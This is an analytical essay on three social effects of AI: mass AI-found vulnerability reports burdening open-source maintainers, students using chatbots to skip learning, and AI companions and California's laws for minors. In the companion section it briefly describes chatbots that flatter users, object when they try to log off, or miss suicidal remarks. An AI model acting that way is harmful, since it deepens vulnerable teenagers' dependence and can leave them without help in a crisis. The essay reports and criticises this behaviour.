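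VulnCheck makes several other complaints in its own account, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Between early September and early November, Anthropic's total of candidate flaws grew by nearly 12,000, while the ledger gained 15 fixes and 1,668 duplicates. VulnCheck traced 442 published vulnerabilities to Anthropic, only about 0.5% of the year's total, and attackers had exploited two of them. VulnCheck means the 0.5% figure as a criticism of Glasswing, but it also suggests that most vulnerabilities come from elsewhere, so maintainers would still be overloaded if Anthropic stopped. KIberblick points out that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and has an interest in the argument.

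The accuracy of the findings is also in dispute. Anthropic reports that 94.2% of the findings it had checked were real. That figure covers only the 6,376 findings that outside security firms reviewed, about 17% of all candidates, and it counts duplicates and bugs that maintainers do not intend to fix. By early November, the maintainers of curl, a widely used free tool for transferring data, had assessed 25 of 34 published Anthropic reports. They rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities and rated the other six as low severity. One project is a small sample, but maintainers' judgements matter more than a security firm's because maintainers have to act on the reports.

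Anthropic says that human review limits how many findings it can report, and that patches lag because they take a long time to create. Its main response, announced in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), was a scanner that sends unreviewed findings straight to projects that ask for them. This removes the queue at Anthropic by moving the checking to maintainers. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) recommends the service only to projects that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. This condition is sensible, but it means the scanner offers little to the projects with the longest queues.

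KIberblick, which runs a smaller search, says maintainers have fixed 80% of the 120 flaws it reported in 15 projects. It credits careful checking before each report. Anthropic averaged about seven reports per project and KIberblick eight, so the number of reports per project does not explain the difference in fix rates. Better evidence in each report might explain it, although KIberblick may also have picked projects with more active maintainers.

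### The PHP emergency

In October 2026, two critical PHP flaws, together nicknamed PHP2Shell, tested every step from finding a flaw to installing its fix. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) provides most of the dates below. Arghire's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (2026) dates the attacks, and *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (2026), also by Arghire, covers the November fixes.

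| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2024 | While repairing a flaw from an outside audit, a PHP developer notices signs of a memory problem. Nobody finds a way to exploit it, and work on a fix stalls. |
| 30 July 2026 | The security firm Calif begins an audit of PHP under a programme run by OpenAI. |
| 11 August | Calif and OpenAI separately report that attackers could use the problem to run their own code on a server. |
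| 24 August | Another firm, Wiz, reports a further way to exploit it. |
| 17 October | Researchers see the first attempts at exploitation. |
| 20 October | The flaws' CVE numbers circulate online, two days before the planned release. |
| 21 October | PHP releases the patches early. Mass attack activity begins shortly afterwards. |
| 19 November | SecurityWeek reports patches for seven more critical flaws, one of them left by an incomplete October fix. |

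The PHP team knew of the underlying problem for about two years without fixing it. Each possible fix had drawbacks, such as breaking other people's extensions to PHP, and the team, which worked by consensus, could not choose between them. The Foundation calls the delay "a structural failure" and blames both how the team made decisions and its lack of resources. Once AI-assisted research had shown how dangerous the problem was, developers made it their top priority and released a patch in ten weeks. The Foundation says this would have been impossible without money to pay several people to work on it full time.

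The separate reports on 11 August also show that secrecy gives little protection once several groups have capable models. The attempts on 17 October came before the leak of 20 October, so somebody either had earlier information or had found the flaw independently.

After the leak, the European Union's computer emergency team and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to prepare to patch (Poireault, 2026, *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch*). Greig (2026) reports in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline. By the end of the month, Whittaker (2026) judged in *PHP had a rough week for security* that defenders had largely averted a wave of mass hacking.

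People in the industry still disagree about whether the alarm was justified, and *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) discusses the question. The lack of a disaster doesn't settle it, because quick patching may have prevented one or the danger may have been smaller than feared. Given the attempts before the patch and the number of sites at risk, taking sites offline for a day looks reasonable.

### Entry rules at curl, arXiv and public agencies

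The PHP reports were accurate and valuable, but many reports that maintainers receive are neither. In 2019 the curl project started a bug bounty, which paid for valid reports of vulnerabilities. The project's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, closed it at the end of January 2026. He explained that more than 15% of reports had once described real vulnerabilities, but fewer than 5% did in 2025. Many senders had asked a chatbot for a flaw and forwarded the answer. If a bounty pays $500 and such a report has a 2% chance of success, the sender earns $10 on average for a few minutes' work and doesn't compensate the maintainers for the time they spend on the report.

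Ending the bounty removed that incentive, and the models improved over the same months. Anthropic says that maintainers have gone from receiving mostly worthless reports to receiving good ones. But since 26 October, curl has accepted reports of low and medium severity only as public posts, because of what the project called an "avalanche". Anyone can now help check those reports, but attackers can read them too. Curl still has a private channel for dangerous flaws. Better models helped with the worthless reports, but they did not give maintainers more time to deal with the rest.

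Other institutions have also tightened their submission rules. arXiv, a website where scientists post papers before peer review, has volunteer moderators who screen submissions. In October 2025, its computer-science section stopped accepting review articles and position papers unless a journal or conference had already accepted them. In January 2026, arXiv also stopped accepting a university email address as sufficient for first-time submitters, who now need to be an author of earlier papers on the site or have a personal endorsement from an established author. This change makes mass submission harder but disadvantages newcomers who know nobody in the field.

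Public agencies have less freedom to turn people away. In 2017 the US telecommunications regulator received about 22 million comments on its internet rules, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. One student used software to submit more than seven million of them. Regulations.gov, the federal government's comment website, has since added a test meant to stop bots. The test blocks crude automation, but not a citizen who pastes in a letter written with AI.

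### What each remedy costs, and whom it shuts out

Staged access gives defenders a head start, but it helps only if they finish repairs before others have comparable models. The head start may be short. By October, Daubois said Mythos had led the field on security "at the time", and PHP's team was using a rival model from OpenAI. The policy also favours organisations with contacts. PHP got access to Mythos mostly through people it knew at Alpha-Omega, an open-source security project, and Daubois also credits the foundation behind the team. A lone maintainer without contacts or a foundation may receive reports of flaws but not get access to the tools.

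Paying maintainers is a direct way to raise the "fixes" term of the backlog rule. Constantin (2026) reports in *A structural failure* that the PHP Foundation wants companies that depend on PHP to contribute, and it is hard to see why volunteers should bear the cost instead. The money on offer is small compared with the workload. The initial $4 million in donations would come to less than $6,000 per project if spread evenly over the 680 projects that have received Anthropic's reports. Credits for AI models can help with checking and patching, but they do not give maintainers an income. The OpenAI Foundation's cyber-resilience grants are another possible source of funding. Paying maintainers does not in itself exclude anyone, though funders may overlook small projects that much other software depends on. PHP's two-year delay also shows that a team needs both a budget and a way to settle disagreements.

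Automated patching would be the easiest way to increase the number of fixes if it worked reliably. *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, tested ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on six serious and complex vulnerabilities. A patch counted as successful only if it closed every known route to exploitation without wrongly changing how the program behaved. Few patches passed. Some covered only part of the vulnerable code, and others satisfied the tests but left the underlying cause in place. The sample was small, both companies have since released stronger models, and human teams make the same mistake, as PHP's incomplete October fix shows. But maintainers who lack time to review reports will also lack time to review patches. If they accept a bad patch unchecked, the report leaves the backlog but the flaw remains, so the project can look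 safer than it is.

Identity checks deter people who send junk reports from throwaway accounts. They don't help when a known sender such as Anthropic submits more reports than maintainers can handle, and they exclude researchers who stay anonymous because they fear legal threats from the company whose product they tested.

A fee or deposit would do more to stop speculative reports. A project might take $20 from each sender and return it unless the report proved careless, which would wipe out the $10 average gain from forwarding a chatbot's guess. A large AI company would barely notice the charge, but a student might not be able to afford it, researchers in some countries would struggle to make the payment, and someone who finds a serious flaw by chance and expects no reward may not bother to report it. For unpaid projects, asking every sender for a small working demonstration of the flaw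 seems a better filter. Preparing one also takes effort, but the requirement favours people who understand what they found over people who can pay.

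## Students who use AI to skip the learning

The effort is the purpose of schoolwork, whereas someone repairing software would gladly be spared it. Suppose a teacher sets ten equations as homework and a pupil pastes them into a chatbot. The answers are correct and clearly explained, and the pupil gets full marks. But the pupil has missed the practice the homework was meant to provide, and can't solve an equation alone in the exam. A more accurate chatbot would not help, because accurate answers are what make copying worthwhile.

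The Star's *More than half of teens use chatbots for schoolwork, survey finds* (2026) reports a Pew Research Center finding that 54% of Americans aged 13 to 17 had used a chatbot for schoolwork. In *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (2026), by the higher-education think tank HEPI, nearly all of the 1,054 British undergraduates surveyed used AI. The Decoder's *95% of UK students now use AI* reports that 61% of them said they had AI explain concepts for assessed work, while 12% said they put AI-written text directly into it, up from 3% in 2024.

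### Marks, practice and competition

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) uses a simple economic model to show how the same tool can help or harm learning. In the model, a student divides effort between research and writing an essay. Both build knowledge, and the writing also earns the mark. AI can make research more productive by explaining hard points, but it can also write the essay. If it does, the student's own work no longer raises the mark, so the student puts less effort into both and learns less.

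*The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) suggests how large the two effects might be, using school records and a survey covering 26,811 pupils in one Chinese county. After six months of AI use, homework marks were 18% higher and the time per assignment had fallen from 64 minutes to 45, but marks in monthly closed-book exams were 20% lower.

Suppose a pupil who does not use AI scores 100 on both, and homework makes up a share *w* of the course mark. A pupil who uses AI then gets:

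course mark = *w* × 118 + (1 − *w*) × 80

Using AI this way raises a pupil's overall mark only if homework counts for more than about 53% of it. But the exam loss builds up over months, and a pupil deciding whether to use AI tonight sees the trade-off as it looks early on. If the exam loss were still only 2%, with the same gain in homework marks, using AI would raise the overall mark whenever homework counted for more than 10% of it.

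Pupils who do their homework without AI spend 19 minutes longer on each assignment than those who use it, and they get lower marks. A teacher who sees the class average rise may also set harder work. Where homework marks help decide who gets a prize or a university place, pupils who do the work honestly are at a disadvantage.

### The Turkish experiment

The best-known test of this mechanism is a field experiment reported in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in PNAS in 2025). It involved nearly 1,000 pupils in about 50 classrooms at a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Over four 90-minute mathematics sessions, one group practised without AI, another used "GPT Base", which resembled ordinary ChatGPT, and a third used "GPT Tutor", which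 ran on the same GPT-4 model but gave hints designed by teachers and withheld the solutions. All three groups then took an exam without AI.

| Group | Practice marks, compared with no AI | Exam marks, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | About the same |

The hints largely removed the harm. But KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that pupils with the tutor did no better in the exam than pupils who had practised alone, despite more than doubling their practice marks. Marks earned with AI available are therefore a poor measure of learning, even when the AI behaves like a good teacher.

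The experiment tested a 2023 model in unusual conditions. Strömberg and colleagues note that the system already contained the practice problems, so pupils could ask for the solution to a problem without first entering it. Newer models make fewer mistakes, which could improve their explanations but also gives pupils less reason to check the answers.

### Why later studies disagree

Hamsa Bastani and Alp Sungu, who worked on the experiment, also worked on a trial with the opposite result. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) studied 7,200 students over three semesters. University teachers designed their own AI tools, such as coaches that ask questions and simulated clients to interview. Researchers randomly chose which classes would get the tools at once and which would wait a term. In exams without AI, the classes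 with the tools gained 0.26 to 0.32 standard deviations, enough to move an average student to about the 60th to 63rd percentile.

The margin of error is wide, from almost no effect to about twice the estimate. The trial was also too small to show which designs worked. Teachers who build a new tool probably rethink the rest of the course too, so some of the gain may come from that rather than from the AI.

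Ordinary chatbots can also help students learn. Contractor and Reyes gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Half were allowed to use AI and were given a logged-in ChatGPT account. These students scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others on an immediate test without AI, and 3.9 points higher a week later. Those who had AI write for them lost their advantage on a second essay, but they were only 9% of the AI users, perhaps seven people.

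Differences in study time may explain much of the disagreement. In the American experiment, both groups studied for the same length of time under supervision, so students with AI used the time they saved to read. The Chinese pupils worked at home and could stop early. About 81% of the AI users there got high marks on homework they finished faster than the fastest pupils without AI, which suggests copying. AI users who spent as long on homework as non-users had only slightly lower exam scores.

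However, the Chinese results are not from a randomised trial. Pupils chose when to start using AI and reported the date afterwards, and the method assumes that without AI their marks would have changed in the same way as those of pupils who never started. But a pupil who is losing interest in school might both start using AI and do worse in exams. The estimated loss in average exam marks is also very large, at 1.4 standard deviations, although Strömberg and colleagues say it would be about half that when measured within single subjects.

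*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten years of records from the mathematics platform ALEKS and concluded that generative AI had reduced both study time and the knowledge students built. According to FutureEd, the changes appeared only in problems that are easy to hand to a chatbot, and they disappeared when someone supervised the student. A general loss of motivation would not produce that pattern, so copying is a more convincing explanation.

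There is also good evidence that AI can teach when a student works with it. *StudentBench* (2026) randomly assigned people preparing for the GRE, an American graduate-school entrance test, to AI tutors, human tutors or unrelated videos. AI and human tutoring produced equivalent gains, though differences of up to a quarter of a standard deviation counted as equivalent. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes a British classroom trial in which human tutors checked each message that Google's LearnLM model drafted and approved the vast majority unchanged.

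### What study modes change

AI companies have responded with modes that guide students towards an answer. OpenAI launched study mode for ChatGPT in July 2025, saying it would help students "work through questions step by step", according to Times Higher Education's *ChatGPT ‘study mode’ feature aims to encourage critical thinking* (2025). OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) explains that the mode consists of extra instructions, written with teachers and other education specialists, for the model to break a problem into steps, check the student's understanding and offer practice. Anthropic introduced a similar Learning Mode for Claude earlier in 2025, as Outlook Business' *OpenAI Launches Study Mode in ChatGPT to Promote Active Learning* notes.

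Google's Guided Learning in Gemini also uses a model tuned to favour understanding over quick answers. Ghahramani's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (2026), a Google DeepMind post, describes a trial with 1,763 pupils in 12 schools. Over eight weeks of teacher-led lessons, pupils using Gemini gained 0.258 standard deviations more in mathematics than a control group. Of the model's messages, 76% included a guiding question and 2% gave a direct solution. Pupils who were already strong in mathematics gained the most.

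Study mode has had more mixed results. In OpenAI's randomised study of more than 300 college students, those using study mode scored about 15% higher in microeconomics than a control group using Google Search and YouTube with AI summaries turned off, but there was no clear difference in neuroscience. Because the control group did not use ordinary ChatGPT, the study does not show that study mode teaches better, which is what a student choosing between the two needs to know. The reviewer in Edutopia's *Putting ChatGPT's Study Mode Through Its Paces* had the most trouble with an essay task. Study mode at first refused to write the essay but later went "off the rails".

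### Whether students choose the harder mode

A study mode can help only students who use it. Common Sense Media's *Parents' Ultimate Guide to ChatGPT Study Mode* explains that students have to select the mode themselves and can still use regular ChatGPT. According to Outlook Business, OpenAI planned to publish usage data, but OpenAI's March 2026 account gives exam results without showing how many students turn the mode on.

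The closest experiment on this choice comes from a programming course. Kapoor, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Student Behaviors and Motivations when using AI Teaching Assistants*, gave 885 students a chatbot that explained concepts but withheld code, with a "See Solution" button beside it. Half pressed the button for at least one of three problems, and 14% pressed it for all three. Students in the weakest quarter of the course were twice as likely as those in the strongest to press it every time. Their reasons included time pressure and a lack of self-control.

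Half the students never pressed the button, although their teachers had told them they were welcome to. This is encouraging, but each weekly lab counted for only 1% of the final grade, and more students would probably press the button if the labs counted for more.

Designing an AI tutor to withhold answers does not make pupils use it. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) followed struggling pupils in 18 Tennessee middle schools for two years. Pupils in randomly chosen grades practised mathematics in compulsory sessions on Khan Academy, an online learning platform, with access to its AI tutor, Khanmigo. Almost all tried the tutor at least once, but the typical pupil messaged it in only 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake, and only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. These pupils learned slightly more than the control group, by 0.06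 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, but this is about the gain that earlier research would predict from Khan Academy without AI.

In January 2026 Khan Academy made its AI tutor, Khanmigo, open automatically, but the message records show no detectable change. Founder Sal Khan had called Khanmigo a "non-event" for most students. In *Khanmigo's First Chapter Changed How I Think About AI*, he says he meant the first version, which the organisation has since redesigned. Pupils in a Stanford study also made little use of an AI reading tutor. LA School Report found that they averaged about two minutes a week in one school district and five in another, although the schools expected two 30-minute sessions. Chalkbeat's *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem* reports that encouragement from human tutors added only one to four minutes.

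Building the tutor into the exercise seems more promising. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with more than 6,000 pupils in which AI help appeared without the pupil asking for it. Pupils with the AI worked more slowly but answered more accurately. A week later, when working without it, they did slightly better than the other pupils, but only where they had needed several correct answers to move on. Even that gain was barely distinguishable from chance. *Investigating Student Interaction Patterns with Large Language Model-Powered Course Assistants* (2025) describes another approach, in which a university's chatbot recognises homework questions and prompts the student to switch to a homework mode. Neither design can stop students from opening a different chatbot.

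### Exams, drafts and detectors

Schools and universities can change how they assess students. The Decoder reports that nearly two-thirds of the students in HEPI's survey said exam formats had changed. A supervised exam stops students from submitting a chatbot's work, but it is poorly suited to testing the skills needed for longer work, such as a dissertation. An oral exam can test whether students understand an essay they handed in. However, 150 students at 15 minutes each would take more than 37 hours to examine, and nervous speakers would be at a disadvantage.

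Teachers can also mark drafts and notes along with the final essay. A chatbot can write drafts too, so this works best when the student has to discuss them or write part of the essay in class. Strömberg and colleagues suggest tracking how long homework takes instead of relying on the mark, according to The Decoder's *A 26,000-student study shows AI's hidden learning cost*. That would catch students who copy answers quickly, but a student who knew about the tracking could leave the page open and do something else.

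AI-writing detectors let teachers keep their existing assignments, but they put honest students at risk of false accusation. Suppose 120 of 1,000 essays contain AI-written text, and a detector catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It will flag 96 correctly and about nine wrongly, so roughly one accused student in 12 is innocent. If the false-alarm rate is 5%, nearly a third of accused students are innocent. Even at 1%, an honest student who submits 30 essays during a degree has a 26% chance of at least one false flag, assuming the errors are independent.

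AI detectors' errors may fall repeatedly on the same people. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang et al., 2023) found that seven early detectors wrongly labelled, on average, more than half of a set of essays by non-native speakers as AI-generated. Like the musicians whom distributors suspected of using AI, a flagged student may have only drafts and notes to offer as proof. A flag can reasonably prompt a conversation about the essay, but it should not be enough for a penalty.

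Rules on AI use may deter some students. *Generative AI in Higher Education* (Contractor and Reyes, 2025) reports that students surveyed at an American college intended to use AI less under stricter policies. Intentions are weak evidence of what students will do, and some students did not know the rules. Authorities are also taking different approaches. Estonia is working with OpenAI to study ChatGPT's effects on nearly 20,000 students aged 16 to 18, while one school district described by LA School Report requires that any extra help teachers arrange come from a human.

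### Can product design or assessment solve it?

The evidence for product design comes from the Turkish tutor and the trial in Sierra Leone, where a guided model avoided harm or improved learning. In both, though, adults chose the tool and pupils used it in class. A company could let schools lock their accounts into a study mode, which would help during lessons. But at home pupils can use a personal account or a competitor's chatbot, and removing the ordinary mode for everyone would mainly drive customers away.

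The Chinese evidence weighs against the claim that only assessment can solve the problem. Pupils there took closed-book exams every month, and the national college entrance exam alone decides university admission, so copied homework could not win anyone a place. Most AI users apparently copied anyway. The Decoder's account suggests this happened because pupils mistake the strain of working alone for a sign that they are learning badly, and because teachers, who usually see a pupil in one subject, do not find a 20% drop unusual. The damage to entrance-exam marks took about two years to appear in full. Supervised exams keep AI from inflating grades and protect students who don't use it, but they do not make students practise.

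Supervised practice deals with that more directly. The Tennessee pupils mostly ignored their AI tutor, but because the sessions were compulsory, they did about 30 more minutes of Khan Academy practice a week, for roughly $15 per pupil per year. Schools could move more homework exercises into lessons, with or without an AI tutor, and leave reading for home. Teachers would then have less class time to explain new material, and someone would have to decide what to cut.

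## AI companions, loneliness and young users

AI companions are chatbots that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support. Replika and Character.AI built products for this purpose, and many people use general assistants such as ChatGPT in the same way. Some teenagers spend their evenings talking to AI companions. Schools can direct what pupils do in lessons, but no institution has much say over what they do after school.

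Suppose a lonely 15-year-old talks to an AI companion for three hours every evening. It praises whatever the teenager writes, objects when they want to log off, and answers a remark about suicide without suggesting anyone who could help. Training can reduce all of these faults in the model's behaviour. But afterwards the teenager may still have nobody to ring and face a long wait to see a counsellor. They may also still spend three hours an evening with the companion, and might even find it harder to switch off because it is kinder and safer.

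The way an AI companion talks affects how long people keep using it. This makes its social effects harder to separate from the model's behaviour than the harm from AI-generated music, which has little to do with how a model talks.

### How much depends on the model

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied the warmth of Llama-3.1-70B, a model that anyone can download. They isolated a pattern in its internal activity that made it more "relationship-seeking", meaning it joked, claimed feelings of its own and showed interest in the user. By adding or subtracting this pattern, they created five versions, from cold and formal to extremely warm. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

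The warmer versions made people sadder when conversations ended than the colder versions did, by 6 points on a 100-point scale, and more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, by about 6 points. Attachment was strongest with a moderately warm model. The typical model released in 2025 was already more than halfway from Llama's ordinary warmth to that level. For every 23 people who got a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more person came to want the AI more while liking it less. A company can therefore weaken attachment by making its model less warm.

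It may have to change how it collects feedback to do so. People found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Companies typically train models on people's reactions to single conversations, when warmth appeals most. Ratings collected after a month of use would favour warmth less.

Kirk and colleagues also randomly assigned people to discuss either emotional matters or British politics. Emotional conversations raised people's reliance on the AI by 8.6 points, about three times the effect of a warm model. This suggests a limit to what retraining a model can achieve, because users choose the topic outside an experiment.

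### Why companion users are lonelier

*Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion, and 68% had asked it for advice. Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness. But about 93% of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship, so even if everyone without such a friendship had used AI as a companion, more than three-quarters of companion users would still have had a strong in-person friendship.

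A link between companion use and loneliness does not show which causes the other. Suppose 200 of 1,000 young people are lonely, and half of them (100 people) try a companion, as do a quarter of the other 800 (200 people). A third of companion users are then lonely, compared with one in seven non-users, although the companion has not changed how anyone feels. A one-off survey would give the same results if companions had made people lonely, or if something else, such as moving to a new town, had separated people from their friends and left them with free evenings. Gallup's researchers say they cannot tell from their findings which of these explanations is right.

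Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. When they measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation, people who increased their chatbot use later felt lonelier. When they used a broader measure of social connection, less connected people later used chatbots more, but chatbot use did not predict a loss of connection. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn suggests that loneliness and chatbot use may each increase the other. That is plausible, but the results depend on which measure is used, and the researchers describe their analysis as exploratory.

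*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, and 439 of them again about a year later. Those who were still heavily engaged tended to have lower wellbeing, which the paper attributes mainly to spending less time with other people in person. But the second survey measured chatbot use, in-person contact and wellbeing all at once, so the pattern could also reflect people who had lost friends for another reason. The estimated effects through in-person contact were also very small, at about 0.02 standard deviations.

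### What the trials found

Randomised trials can establish the direction of cause, but only for the factors they randomise. Researchers from OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran a four-week trial in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). They randomly assigned participants to nine groups, each combining one format (text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice) with one type of topic (personal, non-personal or freely chosen).

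On average, participants ended the month slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so the time of year might explain both changes. People who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it. But participants chose how long to talk, so, as with a survey, this doesn't show that longer use caused either outcome. The differences between the randomised groups were small. People assigned personal topics ended slightly lonelier but less dependent on the chatbot than those who could talk about anything.

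The strongest study of 2026, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. A browser extension blocked the common services and checked for messages sent from other devices. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, enough to move an average person from the 50th to about the 46th percentile of loneliness. That group also met more people face to face. Two weeks after the break ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations, but mood and general wellbeing had not improved.

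About 84% of these people used ChatGPT mainly for productivity rather than company, and only 3% of the conversation topics concerned relationships or personal reflection. When they lost access, some asked relatives for recipes or discussed ideas with colleagues. A chatbot can give a good recipe and still replace a phone call to a relative, so retraining it would not bring the call back. This loss of contact is a social effect in the sense used here, and it may reach far more people than companion apps do.

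The effect is small, and the trial has weaknesses. Participants knew which group they were in, and those who gave up AI for two weeks could earn an $80 bonus. Everyone had agreed in advance to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded the most attached users. About 86% of the two-week group completed the final survey, compared with 74% of the one-day group. The trials by Kirk, Fang and Zhao also studied adults, so they are weak evidence about teenagers, the main concern of the new laws.

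### Reminders, age checks and parental controls

Companies can change a companion product without retraining its model. The simplest measure is a break reminder, a message that suggests stopping after a set time. None of the trials above tested one. California requires a reminder for minors after three hours of continuous use, but the heaviest user in the OpenAI and MIT trial averaged less than 28 minutes a day, so probably no participant would have seen it. Teenagers who do see the reminder can dismiss it and keep using the product.

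To set stricter limits for minors, a company must know which users are minors. Age verification requires an identity document or a face scan. Age prediction estimates age from behaviour, such as the topics people discuss and the hours when they are online. OpenAI introduced age prediction in ChatGPT in early 2026. The company gives apparent minors a restricted version, and adults misclassified as minors can prove their age with a selfie or an identity document.

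Even a fairly accurate age predictor will wrongly flag many adults, who must then hand over a document or photograph to get the full product back. If a tenth of users are minors, and the software catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of adults, a third of the people it flags will be adults. The records they hand over can leak. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that hackers might have obtained identity photographs of about 70,000 users from a contractor that had used them to review age disputes.

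Character.AI went further in November 2025 and stopped offering open-ended chat to under-18s, after first limiting them to two hours a day. They could still use other features, such as making stories and videos. The policy addresses flattery and long chat sessions, but only on one service and for users the company identifies as under 18. A teenager can borrow an adult's account or move to a general chatbot. In the Kirk study, most of the British adults who had sought companionship or emotional support from AI had used products such as ChatGPT, and few had used a dedicated companion.

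When Zhang and colleagues followed up with 439 Character.AI users, 108 had stopped using it, but those who had used chatbots more intensively at the start were more likely to continue. This supports limits that apply by default, since the people who most need limits will probably be less likely to turn on optional ones.

Parental controls let a parent link accounts, restrict hours or switch off features, and some send an alert when a child seems in danger. They work best for children whose parents have time to set them up. They can also discourage a teenager from mentioning abuse at home or thoughts of suicide if the teenager expects the chatbot's operator to tell a parent.

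Effective referral to crisis services depends on both the model's behaviour and the capacity of those services. The system has to recognise that a user may be suicidal, even from an indirect remark, and then show a helpline or connect the user to one. Training can improve recognition and stop the model from giving a dangerous reply, but it can't increase the number of staff on the helpline.

### The lawsuits and the laws that followed

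Lawsuits over teenagers' deaths drew attention to these products. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide following months of conversations with its chatbots. In January 2026 the company and Google, also a defendant, agreed to settle with her and other families. The parents of Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had discouraged him from seeking their help. Courts are well suited to such cases because lawyers can examine what a chatbot wrote to one person, but someone who has gradually seen less of their friends would find it much harder to show what caused the change.

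California has two laws on AI companions, both written by state senator Steve Padilla. The governor signed the first, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), in October 2025. He signed the second, Adam's Law, named after Raine, on 10 September 2026. Its main duties begin in July 2027, and GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) has the full text.

| Subject | SB 243 | Adam's Law, for users under 18 |
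|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Operators must tell users that the companion is AI if a reasonable person could think it human, and must always tell known minors | Operators must repeat the notice during long conversations |
| Time | Known minors get a reminder to take a break at least every three hours | By default, one hour per session and two hours per day |
| Crisis protocol | No companion may operate without one; it must refer suicidal users to a crisis service, and operators must publish details | In an imminent emergency, operators must alert a linked parent or offer a direct connection to a helpline |
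| Sexual material | Operators must take reasonable measures to keep it from known minors | The measures must also cover simulated romantic interest |
| Reporting | From July 2027, operators report each year how many crisis referrals they made and what protocols they use | Independent auditors check compliance, and the attorney general publishes an annual report from 2028 |
| Right to sue | An injured person can claim actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees | Public prosecutors can sue, as can a harmed child or a parent on the child's behalf |

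SB 243 defines a companion chatbot as one that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. It exempts bots used only for tasks such as customer service or technical help. ChatGPT probably counts as a companion because its uses go beyond those tasks. This definition fits how people use chatbots better than one that covers only apps sold as companions.

Under SB 243, an operator owes extra protection only to users it knows are minors, so it has a reason not to find out. Adam's Law removes that incentive by requiring operators either to determine users' ages or to give everyone the main protections for children. Operators can use an age bracket supplied by the phone's operating system or app store, so each company doesn't have to collect documents, though a child using a parent's phone may pass as an adult. Protecting everyone would avoid age checks,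 but it would also apply children's limits to adults.

Adam's Law also has separate rules for what a model says and how the product works. Operators must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from flattering children excessively, discouraging breaks, claiming to be conscious, or encouraging children to rely on it for emotional support. Companies would mostly meet those duties through training. Under the rules for product settings, notifications and memory of past conversations are off by default, and only a parent can change the time limits. The daily limit applies to each operator separately, so a teenager could spend two hours with one company's companion and then two with another's.

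If a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm before any harm occurs, the California law lets the company offer the child a direct connection to a helpline instead of alerting a parent. The company must try to notify a parent if it knows that conversations with the chatbot have led to death or serious self-harm. This is weaker than the description in Lecher (2026), *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*, which says companies must alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. Giving companies this choice seems right for a teenager who is afraid of a parent, but many parents may expect an alert and not get one.

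Adam's Law deletes SB 243's special duties towards known minors, including the three-hour reminder. If the deletion takes effect in January 2027, as is usual for Californian laws, minors may have neither those protections nor the new law's until July. The crisis protocol, which covers users of all ages, stays in force throughout.

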